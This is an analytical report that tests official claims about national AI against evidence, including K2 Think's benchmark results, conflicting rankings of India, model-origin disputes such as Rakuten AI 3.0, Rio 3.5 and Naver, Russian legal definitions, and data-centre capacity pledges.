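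## Claims about model performance and national rank

On 9 September 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Think, a language model it had developed with the Emirati technology company G42. K2 Think has 32 billion parameters and is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before answering. MBZUAI (2025) said that the model "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger" and leads all open-source models in mathematics.

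Two members of Abu Dhabi's council on AI and advanced technology endorsed the model in the same announcement. Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, who also chairs the university's board, spoke of "the new global benchmark set by K2 Think". Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the university was pushing the frontier of AI. The developers released the weights, the training data, and their scores for K2 Think and eleven rivals, so outsiders could examine the claim in unusual detail.

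### How K2 Think came out ahead

The number 20 fits DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as K2 Think. To compare the two in mathematics, the developers used four sets of competition problems. Two came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), in its 2024 and 2025 editions, and one from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each of these has 30 questions. The fourth set consisted of the 173 hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. The developers then pooled all 263 questions and reported the share that each model answered correctly. If a, b and c are a model's scores on the three contests and d is its score on Omni-MATH, then

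pooled score = (30a + 30b + 30c + 173d) / 263.

The table gives the developers' own figures for four models. The last column adds an average that weights the four tests equally. The second row, explained below, shows K2 Think without outside help, and its pooled score uses the same formula.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH (hardest) | Pooled score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
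| K2 Think, full system | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think, no outside help | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Nemotron 32B (Nvidia) | 87.09 | 82.71 | 67.29 | 58.88 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 89.58 | 84.59 | 81.88 | 57.76 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.87 | 82.49 | 83.54 | 53.22 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

K2 Think has the best pooled score, 3.6 points above DeepSeek V3.1. But DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher on all three contests, by almost ten points on the Harvard-MIT problems. K2 Think's lead comes entirely from Omni-MATH, which has 173 of the 263 pooled questions (66%). When the four tests count equally, K2 Think falls behind both larger models.

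This weighting was one of several objections from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university group that studies the reliability of AI systems. The lab published its critique, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, on its website soon after the launch. It also runs MathArena, which had supplied the Harvard-MIT questions. Pooling by number of questions is a normal way to combine tests, and nothing suggests that the developers chose it to make their model look better. However, it gave most of the weight to the test on which K2 Think did best against its rivals, and that test had a more serious problem.

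### What ETH Zurich found

Researchers at ETH Zurich searched K2 Think's training data for test questions and found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH problems there.

Nobody knows how much the overlap affected K2 Think's score. The model scored 60.73%, or about 105 correct answers. If familiarity made no difference, it would have solved about 61% of the unseen problems too. If it had solved 75% of the 87 problems it had trained on (a hypothetical figure), or about 65, it would have solved only 40 of the other 86, which is 47%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 57.76% on the whole set, so even a modest advantage on familiar problems would have been enough to change the order.

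The rival models may have had the same advantage. Omni-MATH had been public since 2024, and most of the companies behind those models do not release their training data. The AIME problems also circulate widely, and *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found signs that most leading models had already been trained on the 2024 problems. The two 2025 contests are therefore the cleaner part of the comparison. On those 60 questions, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B each scored about 83%, while K2 Think scored about 77% even with its outside help.

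About 22% of the coding test, a set of 599 programming problems called LiveCodeBench, was also in the training data. K2 Think scored 63.97, which was respectable but not exceptional. The developers wrote that it had far outperformed OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B, which they said had scored 42.20. In their own table, 42.20 is a different model's score, and GPT-OSS 20B has 73.22, about nine points more than K2 Think. This looks like a copying error, but anyone who read only the text would have thought K2 Think did better.

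Another objection was that the developers tested K2 Think and its rivals differently. In the full K2 Think system, a second model first writes a short plan for solving the problem. K2 Think then produces three answers, and an outside model picks the one it rates highest. The rival models each gave a single answer without a plan. The developers averaged 16 runs for every model, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove the difference in method.

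If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, three independent attempts and a judge that never makes a mistake would raise its success rate to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. In practice the gains are smaller because models tend to repeat their errors and judges are fallible. K2 Think's planning and selection raised its AIME 2025 score from 77.72 to 81.24 and its Harvard-MIT score from 66.46 to 73.75.

Without the planner and judge, K2 Think's pooled score is 63.6, below DeepSeek V3.1's 64.4, so the claim to beat a model twenty times larger fails on the developers' own numbers, even before correcting for contamination. The full system can be fairly defended, because visitors to the K2 Think website use it rather than the bare model, and the developers described its parts openly and measured what each contributed. But the same planner and judge could have helped DeepSeek or Nemotron too, and the headline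 counted only K2 Think's own 32 billion parameters, leaving out the outside model that chose the answers.

The lab also found that the developers had run GPT-OSS at medium instead of high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers, and had tested old versions of some rival models. For example, the developers reported the original release of DeepSeek's earlier model, R1, and left out the updated one, explaining that the update performed much like V3.1. The largest discrepancy was for Qwen3 30B, a Chinese model about as big as K2 Think. The developers recorded 58.14 for it on AIME 2025, while the lab gives 85.00, a difference of eight questions out of 30.

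Together, these corrections reverse the ranking among models of K2 Think's size. On AIME 2025, without outside help, K2 Think scored 77.72, Nemotron 32B 82.71 and Qwen3 30B 85.00. Nemotron is an especially close comparison because Nvidia built it from Qwen2.5, the same Chinese open-weight model that K2 Think's developers used. The test has only 30 questions, worth 3.3 points each, so K2 Think trailed Nemotron by about one and a half questions and Qwen3 by a little over two. Those margins are too small to prove that K2 Think was worse than either model, but the scores give no support to the claim that it was better than models many times larger.

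K2 Think was still a competent small model that came within a few points of much larger ones on hard mathematics. Few people could have objected if the university had said that. The developers were also more guarded in their technical account than in the press announcement, calling their conclusions preliminary and promising fuller comparisons.

### What the next version changed

MBZUAI released a second version in January 2026. Its announcement, *K2 Think V2* (2026), does not mention the Swiss analysis, but several changes appear to respond to it. The developers said they had removed training questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, and they commissioned an evaluation from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The scores in IFM's *K2 Think V2*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, are now averages of single answers, the method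 used for rival models in September. The page's list of tests no longer includes Omni-MATH.

Under that stricter method, the new model scored 90.42 on AIME 2025 and 84.79 on the Harvard-MIT problems, compared with 77.72 and 66.46 for the first version without help. These are large gains, but the new model has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the first, so its results can't support the original argument that a small model beats giant ones. Outside mathematics, the scores hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the new model scored 9.5, slightly less than the old system's 9.95.

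MBZUAI also narrowed its headline, now calling K2 Think the strongest "fully open-source" reasoning model, a category that excludes every model whose developers don't release their training data. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* gives the model 11 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, against a median of 8 for open-weight models of similar size. That score is well above average for its class, but this is a much smaller claim than a new global benchmark.

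In January MBZUAI (2026) described the new version as the first to be open "from end-to-end", although the previous September it had already called K2 Think fully open source, including its training data. But the change in testing seems to have lasted. For the much larger K2 Horizon, which the same institute released in September 2026, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* takes rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis wherever that company had tested them. Using an outside company's scores prevents a developer from understating its rivals' performance through its own testing, even by accident.

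A German project had a similar problem in public. Germany's economy ministry funds Soofi S, a model that a group of research institutes and companies released in July 2026 as the best fully open model in both German and English. Readers who searched its training data found questions from GPQA, a well-known test made up of graduate-level science questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains that the team meant to train only on practice questions, which its software identified by the label "train". But GPQA has no practice questions, and its publishers had filed the test questions under that label.

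The team documented the error, dropped GPQA from its comparison, recalculated the results for all 16 models and reported that their ranking had not changed. The problem had not been visible in the scores, because the model's GPQA result rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, in line with its progress on other tests. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, then tested the model on questions it had kept private and broadly confirmed the results, though a check by a partner is weaker evidence than an independent one.

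Both teams could be caught because they had published their training data. Most developers do not, so readers of their scores have to trust that the test data did not leak into training. The position paper *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* surveyed 30 models and found that only nine had reported on such overlap, four of them by releasing their training data for others to measure. A government that wants its national model to look good is therefore safer keeping the data closed, and an outsider comparing an open national model with a closed foreign one can inspect the training data of only the open model.

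### India's two ranks

Other people can check a model's benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark, but no such test exists for a country's rank. A minister can also choose which of many rankings to cite.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, shared a panel with Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund. Georgieva had put India in a second group of countries in AI. Vaishnaw said that India was "clearly in the first group" and cited Stanford University's rankings as evidence.

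Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines dozens of indicators, including research papers, notable models, private investment, workers' AI skills and public policy. India ranked third in the late 2025 edition, behind the United States and China. Many of the indicators count totals, which favours big countries, and India has a very large number of software engineers who use and build AI tools. The order changes when readers switch the tool to figures per person.

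Whatever basis Georgieva used to sort the countries, the IMF's published measure is its AI Preparedness Index. The index scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation and links with other economies, and regulation. It measures how ready an economy is to adopt AI widely and cope with the consequences, and it does not test AI models. When the IMF released the index in 2024, India scored about 0.49 and ranked 72nd, a little above the average for emerging economies (0.46) and well below the average for advanced ones (0.68).

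An invented example shows how both results can be right. Country A has a billion people and one AI engineer for every 10,000, which makes 100,000 engineers. Country B has ten million people and one for every 1,000, which makes 10,000. A company choosing where to hire would rank A first, while an economist asking whether the typical hospital or tax office can find someone to run an AI system would rank B first.

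India resembles Country A, so Vaishnaw and the IMF each had a real ranking to cite. Tortoise's Global AI Index, the British ranking described earlier, produced a third result, placing India tenth in 2024.

The Stanford figures support India's third place better than they support Vaishnaw's phrase "clearly in the first group". The United States scored about 79 points, China about 37, India about 22 and South Korea, in fourth place, about 17. India was much closer to the countries below it than to China. The largest gap was between the United States and China, so dividing the countries there would put the United States in a group of its own. A minister could still define the first group as the top five and be right, but Stanford publishes ranks and scores, not groups, and Vaishnaw added the word "clearly".

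Like Singapore's third place in the Tortoise index, both rankings are weak evidence of how good the country's models are, since a country can do well on talent and investment while its companies mostly use foreign models. It is also unclear which list South Korea's government means when it aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

### The American lead and the Chinese gap

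For the United States and China, direct tests of models are better evidence than national indexes, because both countries have many strong models and independent groups test them as soon as they appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis ranked the same two models first and second that week.

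An American official who says that American companies have the strongest publicly available models is therefore making an accurate claim. The broader claim that the United States leads in AI is harder to defend. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. A ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi that wants to run a model on its own machines may care more about that ranking than about Epoch's.

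In early 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four months to fourteen. By that measure, Chinese claims to be close behind are reasonable, though a claim to be level would not be. David Sacks's 2025 estimate of 18 to 24 months is much too long if it refers to models, but it may be closer for the chips they run on.

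Epoch found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month gap corresponds to roughly eight points. This conversion is rough, and it becomes less accurate when progress speeds up, because the same number of months then represents a wider gap in ability. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, so a Chinese laboratory whose lag in months stayed the same could still fall further behind in points.

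These indexes cover only models that testers can access. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies or the Chinese state may have some too. The indexes therefore can't be used to confirm or refute claims about secret systems.

### Russia among seven countries, then three

Russian officials have mostly claimed rank by counting Russia among the few countries with home-grown AI. Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin put the number of such countries at seven in November 2025, and Putin put it at perhaps three in May 2026. In July, Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information policy committee in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, also spoke of three.

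The number fell from seven to three in half a year because the officials were counting differently, not because four countries had lost their AI. If a country qualifies by training a foundation model from scratch, more than seven do. Besides the United States and China, the list would include the United Arab Emirates, with the model underneath the new K2 Think, and Germany, with Soofi S. Switzerland's technical universities trained Apertus, a Spanish supercomputing centre trained Alia, and France has Mistral. The same test, applied strictly, would exclude some Russian models because they started from foreign ones.

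A stricter standard would require a country to make its own chips as well. China would come closest to meeting it, and Russia would not qualify, since its own AI companies blame their lag on chips they cannot buy. A looser standard might require a complete set of popular national services, such as a search engine, a cloud provider and a chatbot that many citizens use. Russia, with Yandex and Sberbank, does well by that standard, which may be roughly what the officials mean. But South Korea, where Naver runs both a leading search engine and its own language models, would qualify too. It is hard to find a standard that only three countries meet, with Russia among them.

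Even a generous count doesn't measure quality, because a country can train a weak model from scratch. Sberbank's Gref and Frolov have made more modest claims about quality, and their figures are roughly consistent. Gref said Russia trails China by six months, and China trails the United States by an average of seven. The total of thirteen months is close to Frolov's figure of twelve months behind the best American models.

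That agreement makes the estimates more plausible but doesn't verify them, since both come from the same bank. But Frolov's estimate is specific enough to check. On Epoch's trend, a model twelve months behind would score about 14 points below the leader, or around 160 in November 2026. If the best Russian model scored 160, that would support Sberbank's account, while a score of 145 would mean the lag was closer to two years. An outside laboratory could run the tests on at least the open version of GigaChat without permission.

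## Claims that a model or machine was built at home

Putin counted three countries with their own AI, and Sberbank counted seven. Such counts depend on what makes a model a country's own. Officials call a model "national" or "sovereign" whether a local team trained it from scratch or only fine-tuned a foreign model.

### Degrees of origin

A team can copy a foreign model's architecture or its weights. The architecture is the network's design, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect. Copying a published architecture saves on research, but the team still has to pay for the training. If it copies the weights, it skips most of the training as well.

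| Degree | What the home team supplies | What comes from abroad | What an outsider would find in the published files |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, own architecture | Design, data and all weights | Usually chips and software tools | No match with a known model |
| Foreign architecture, new weights | Data and all weights | The design | The design matches a known model and the weights do not |
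| Borrowed component | Most of the weights | One finished part, such as the part that processes images | Matching weights in that part only |
| Fine-tuned foreign model | Further training, some data | The design and the starting weights | Weights close to those of a known model |
| Merge of foreign models | The mixing proportions | The design and all the weights | Weights that are an average of known models |

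The line between home-built and foreign models is blurry, especially for fine-tuned models. Months of further training on a huge collection of local text can change a model a great deal, while an afternoon of fine-tuning barely changes it. K2 Think was fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and gained a lot from the extra training.

Training from scratch has the most political value because it supports a claim of independence. When Rio de Janeiro presented a family of AI models in April 2026, the head of the city's IT company wanted Rio to develop AI "without depending on foreign platforms", according to Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026). A country that has trained one model from scratch also has engineers who can train the next, and it would need them if Alibaba or DeepSeek stopped publishing model weights. Voters and budget committees also easily understand the claim "we built it ourselves".

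The practical case for independence is weaker than the political one. Once a ministry has an open-weight model on its own servers, nobody can take it back, and the ministry can modify and run it without telling the original developer. But the ministry can't control whether a better version will come out next year.

Building on someone else's open model is respectable. Many developers publish their models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to change a model, redistribute it and make money from it. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a post on a programming blog, explains that whoever distributes the new version must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the original attribution notices.

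Nex-AGI, a Shanghai laboratory, openly states on its model page, *Nex-N2-Pro*, that it made the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In one blog's test, which gave both models the same programming task, Qwen3.5 scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83. One task is a narrow test, but the 41-point gain suggests that the laboratory added something of value to a model it did not train from scratch.

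### The configuration file of Rakuten AI 3.0

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 and called it "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". Japan's economy ministry and a government development agency had paid part of the training cost through GENIAC, a programme that subsidises computing for Japanese AI developers. The claim was about a project they had funded, so it counts as a government claim under the rule set out earlier. Rakuten (2026) said the model had about 700 billion parameters and that the company had developed it by "leveraging the best from the open source community", but did not say whose work it had used.

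Outsiders discovered the origin of Rakuten AI 3.0 within a day, according to KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). Published weights normally come with a configuration file, which specifies the shape of the network that software should load them into. Rakuten's file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". It listed 61 layers and a width of 7,168, the same as in DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. A developer could change the label, but the weights will not load unless the dimensions are right.

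A configuration file shows a model's architecture but not where its weights came from, so Rakuten could have copied DeepSeek's design and trained its own weights. KOCPC's account of the licence makes that unlikely. DeepSeek's licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep its copyright notice. Rakuten left the notice out and published under its own licence, then added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after people complained. That file is consistent with a model containing DeepSeek's weights, though it could also cover copied code. Both sets of weights are public, so comparing them would show whether Rakuten used DeepSeek's.

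KOCPC is a Taiwanese consumer technology site, and its article is openly mocking. According to the site, Rakuten claimed the model was "domestically developed", but that phrase is not in Rakuten's English press release. Rakuten's actual wording is harder to call false, since a fine-tuned foreign model could well be the largest high-performance model that any Japanese company has released. But fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so if Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, DeepSeek chose the size that Rakuten boasted about.

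Japanese developers could already credit a base model simply by including its name in their own model's name. Rakuten compared its model with two named this way, GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B and ABEJA-QwQ32b, which came from OpenAI and Alibaba models. A Japanese AI researcher quoted by KOCPC pointed out that Rakuten itself had been open about building an earlier model on one from the French company Mistral. Naming DeepSeek would have been more awkward because Japan's government had warned its ministries about the risks of using it, and Toyota and SoftBank had banned their employees from doing so.

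### How Nex-AGI recognised its own model in Rio 3.5

Comparing models' weights gives much stronger evidence, as a case in Rio de Janeiro showed in June 2026. IplanRio, the city's IT company, had just released Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion parameters. The company originally described it as a "frontier-class general-purpose AI model" developed by further training Qwen 3.5, according to a preserved copy of *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*.

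On 14 June the user 00INDEX, writing on behalf of Nex-AGI, posted an analysis on the laboratory's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user argued that every weight in Rio's model was an average of the corresponding weights in two other models, roughly 60% Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen, and that there was no sign of training by IplanRio.

Developers make such a merge by taking two models with the same architecture and averaging them number by number. If α is the share that comes from Nex, then

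Rio = α × Nex + (1 − α) × Qwen.

Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen).

Nex-AGI started from Qwen, so the bracket on the right is the change that Nex-AGI's training made to each weight. If Rio's model is a merge, each of its weights must differ from Qwen's by the same fraction of that change. Suppose one weight is 0.200 in Qwen and 0.300 in Nex. In a merge with α = 0.6, it would be 0.260, because 0.060 is 0.6 of 0.100. One weight could fit this pattern by coincidence, but the model has hundreds of billions of weights.

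Nex-AGI's analysts estimated α separately for different parts of the network and got values from 0.571 to 0.586, according to AkitaOnRails. They also measured how closely Rio's changes to Qwen's weights matched the direction of Nex's changes, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional. The values were between 0.984 and 0.993. Squaring them shows that Nex's changes can account for about 97% to 99% of Rio's. Two teams that trained the same base model separately would be expected to change its weights in largely unrelated directions, so similar training methods can't explain a match this close.

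The analysts also did a weaker test. IplanRio ran its model with a hidden instruction telling it that it was Rio. The analysts removed the instruction and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The name "Nex" came up in 95 of the answers and "Rio" in none. Models sometimes give the wrong name because they picked it up from other models' text during training, so this result would not prove much without the evidence from the weights.

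Nex-AGI had an interest in the outcome, and the blog's author did not repeat the calculations. But IplanRio conceded the main point. The city describes the model on its corrected page, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, as a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5, followed by distillation, a form of training in which a stronger model teaches a weaker one. It says staff uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of the finished one, and it apologises.

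Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, reported a fuller defence that IplanRio sent to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. The company pointed out that both models' licences allow modification, and said that merging them was fiscally responsible because it gave the city good results with little computing. It blamed the missing credit to Nex-AGI on human error.

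The defence of merging is sound, since a city has no reason to pay for training that others have already done. The explanation that the wrong model was uploaded is less convincing. It could explain why Nex-AGI found no sign of training by IplanRio, but not why the original page credited only Qwen, since the finished model would also have contained Nex-N2-Pro. Publishing the finished model would let others check whether IplanRio had trained it further.

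IplanRio's test scores don't show what the company contributed either. Its original page compared Rio 3.5 with Qwen, and Rio did slightly worse on three tests, including one set of exam questions where it scored 94.6 against Qwen's 94.9. Where Rio did better, the Nex component could account for the gain. The relevant comparison was with Nex-N2-Pro alone, and Nex-AGI suggested that mixing in Qwen might have made Nex-N2-Pro worse.

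Rio's officials had sometimes been candid. AkitaOnRails cites an interview with the news site Mobile Time in which the IT company's president, João Carabetta, said his team had made the previous generation by modifying Qwen. But Eduardo Cavaliere, who became vice-mayor after the 2024 election, gave a very different impression of the project in a post describing an AI model trained in Rio with public funding over the past year.

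These claims came from a city and were mostly about the city, so they are a borderline case of claims about national AI. The method works for any open-weight model if the models it was probably built from are also public. It fails when a government keeps its model closed, and it becomes harder to apply the more that further training changes the weights.

### The encoder that cost Naver its place

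The South Korean government checked such claims itself, as part of a contest. The Ministry of Science and ICT is funding an independent national foundation model and leases chips for the competing teams. It began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, NC AI and Naver Cloud, and plans to keep two by the end of 2026. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the aim is to reduce dependence on foreign AI and help make the country one of the world's top three in the field. From the start, the ministry's guidance ruled out models made by fine-tuning foreign ones.

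The ministry announced the results of the first round on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a review by ten outside experts for 35, and the opinions of 49 professional users, including AI start-up founders, for 25. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG, the winner, scored 33.6, 31.6 and a full 25, for a total of 90.2. The five teams averaged 79.7.

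NC AI dropped out because its benchmark results were too low. Naver passed the benchmarks but failed on originality. Its model could handle images and sound as well as text, which required encoders, components that turn pictures or audio into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver had taken an encoder, including its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen.

When both models are public, an outsider can easily check a component like this by subtracting Alibaba's encoder weights from Naver's. The differences will be zero if nobody has retrained the encoder. The ministry didn't need to make this comparison, because Naver had mentioned the encoders in its technical report. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that teams could use open-source designs but had to clear the weights and train again on their own data, and that Naver had used the weights as they were.

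Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was only a small part of the project. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the ministry did not consider this statement because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Ryu added that, as far as he knew, Naver had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders. The company accepted the decision and did not apply for the vacant place in the second round.

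Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought that a model intended for the country's core infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that what matters is whether the country has the right to modify the model and run it independently, not whether it was trained from scratch. On that view Naver had done nothing wrong, since the licence allowed both modification and independent use.

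If the purpose is control, Kyung-jeon Lee has the better argument. Alibaba can't switch off an encoder that sits on Naver's servers, and Naver could have replaced it. But the ministry also wanted to know whether Korean teams could build every part themselves, and a team that borrows a part hasn't shown that it can. The ministry had announced its definition in advance, so Naver could hardly complain that the standard was new. However, a pass-or-fail test treats one borrowed encoder much like a renamed foreign model. Ryu said the ministry would consult on more detailed guidelines for the next round, possibly with graded scores.

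The project lost its most famous technology company when Naver was expelled. A government that only wanted something to boast about would have been tempted to overlook the encoder. Because this government enforced the rule, its claims about the origins of the remaining models are more credible than if they rested on the companies' word alone. The expert panel also examined training logs, which record how a model's learning progressed and are rarely seen by outsiders.

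### "Sovereign" and "national" in Russian law

In July 2026 Russia's State Duma passed a law on support for artificial intelligence that defines two kinds of Russian model. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), a "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company has developed and deployed entirely by itself, controlling every stage and keeping the data on servers in Russia. A "national" model may contain foreign components as long as they are open-source.

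Few Russian models seem to meet the stricter definition. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an independent Russian newspaper that publishes from exile and is critical of the Kremlin, tested the main ones and concluded that all except Sberbank's GigaChat build on Alibaba's Qwen. Its list of Qwen-based models includes the assistant from the technology company Yandex and models from T-Bank, the mobile operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries. The summary of its findings in bne IntelliNews does not describe the tests in detail.

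Yandex itself says in its technical documentation that it started training from Qwen's weights instead of random ones, and that this cut the time for a full training cycle to about a tenth. That is a sensible choice for a company short of chips, but it means that one of the two firms whose products Putin ranked among the world's best in November 2025 builds on a Chinese model.

GigaChat's developers acknowledged taking inspiration from DeepSeek V3, which suggests that GigaChat has a foreign architecture but weights trained in Russia. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat got fairly basic tasks wrong, which fits Alexander Vedyakhin's modest pitch to foreign buyers in June. Russia's most independent model may therefore be weaker than the ones that borrow from Alibaba, so an official can boast about either independence or performance, depending on the occasion.

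The law could make such boasts more precise if officials use its terms carefully. Under the strict definition, Russia could still claim to have sovereign models, though perhaps from only one family. But models that started from Qwen will be able to use the label "national", which sounds thoroughly home-made to anyone who has not read the law. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, had a different objection, that the law would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex. Under the law's wording, Yandex's current models would appear to count as "national" rather than sovereign, so Sberbank would gain most if the state ever reserved contracts for sovereign AI.

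### The robot dog at India's AI summit

Hardware can be even easier to trace than software. In February 2026 Galgotias University, a private Indian university, displayed a four-legged robot it had named Orion at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi. On 17 February Neha Singh, who teaches communications at the university, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university's Centre of Excellence had developed the robot.

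Viewers recognised the robot dog almost immediately as the Go2, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The Go2's starting price is $1,600, and researchers and teachers use it widely (Roy, 2026, *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*). Singh had also presented what she said was India's first drone soccer arena, engineered entirely at the university. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, found that the drone closely resembled a model sold by a South Korean company.

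The government had already repeated the story. The IT ministry's account on X had posted a clip from the DD News report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who had told Davos a month earlier that India was clearly in the first group of AI nations, shared footage of the robot in a post praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is another name for India). Both posts later disappeared. Vaishnaw may not have known where the robot came from, and an assistant may have written the post. It was still an overstatement, because putting the robot in a post about sovereign technology gave the university's claim official backing.

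The next day the authorities told the university to take down its stand. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that "misinformation cannot be encouraged" and that the organisers wanted to avoid controversy over exhibits. The university first denied claiming to have built the robot and complained of a "propaganda campaign". It then apologised and blamed Singh, who it said had been "ill-informed" and had no permission to speak to the press.

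Opposition politicians also blamed the government. The Congress party accused it of making India a laughing stock, and Mahua Moitra, an opposition member of parliament, told Vaishnaw to resign. In terms of the earlier model, the claim had a very high chance of exposure, because thousands of people already owned or had used the same product. An official weighing the risks would not have made it, so the minister's post was most likely careless.

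The episode overshadowed more serious Indian work, including that of Sarvam, the start-up that the IT ministry chose in April 2025 to build the country's first sovereign language model. A month later, Sarvam released a 24-billion-parameter model that it had made by adapting Mistral Small, the French company Mistral's open model, to ten Indian languages. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* (2025) reports that the model matched or beat larger American models on multilingual tests, by Sarvam's account, but was about 1% less accurate than Mistral Small on English and general knowledge.

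The magazine calls that model a "homegrown alternative" to Western ones in the same paragraph in which it names the French base. Because people knew about the base, the argument that followed was about the model's uptake rather than its origin. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, complained that only 23 people had downloaded it in its first two days. At the February summit, Sarvam presented two larger models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and said it had trained both from scratch in India. That claim puts the new models at the opposite end of the scale from the one Sarvam adapted from Mistral's. Anyone with the weights can start checking the claim by opening the configuration files.

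## Claims about data centres, chips and investment

Researchers can often check a claim that a country built its own model by examining files that anyone can download. Checking a claim about a data centre takes land records, planning files and grid agreements, and sometimes a visit to the site. Data centres also take years to build, so officials have many chances to announce them before they exist.

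### From pledge to working capacity

A data centre goes through roughly eight steps before customers use it. The order varies because some developers get planning permission before they find a customer, and several steps can run at once.

| Step | What exists afterwards | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A statement of intent | The exact wording |
| Signed contract | A legal duty to someone who can sue | Who signed, though the terms are usually private |
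| Land | A site the developer owns or rents | Land records |
| Planning permission | The right to build | The local council's files |
| Power connection agreement | A promised supply in megawatts, with a date | Statements by the developer or grid operator |
| Construction | A building with power and cooling | The site itself, or satellite photographs |
| Installed chips | Machines that can run AI | Company accounts and suppliers' statements |
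| Use | Customers running work on the machines | Customers' statements and revenue |

An official could speak of "100 megawatts of AI capacity" after any of these steps, and most listeners would picture the last one. Even specialist reporting can fail to distinguish between them. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* described the Glomfjord site in Norway as operational, with 30 megawatts of capacity. The site belongs to Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips and is backed by Nvidia. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites an October report that Nscale's main Norwegian site was six months late, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running. If that site is Glomfjord, as the matching figure suggests, about a fifth of its planned capacity was in operation.

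A conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to Computer Weekly, although suppliers can deliver prefabricated units within months. In Britain the power connection often takes longer than the building. The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reports that some projects face waits of nearly a decade for enough power. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The energy nexus* (2026) describes gas supply and private energy parks as alternatives to the electricity grid. Britain's existing data centres total 2.4 gigawatts, according to Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid*, and 1.7 of those are within 20 miles of London.

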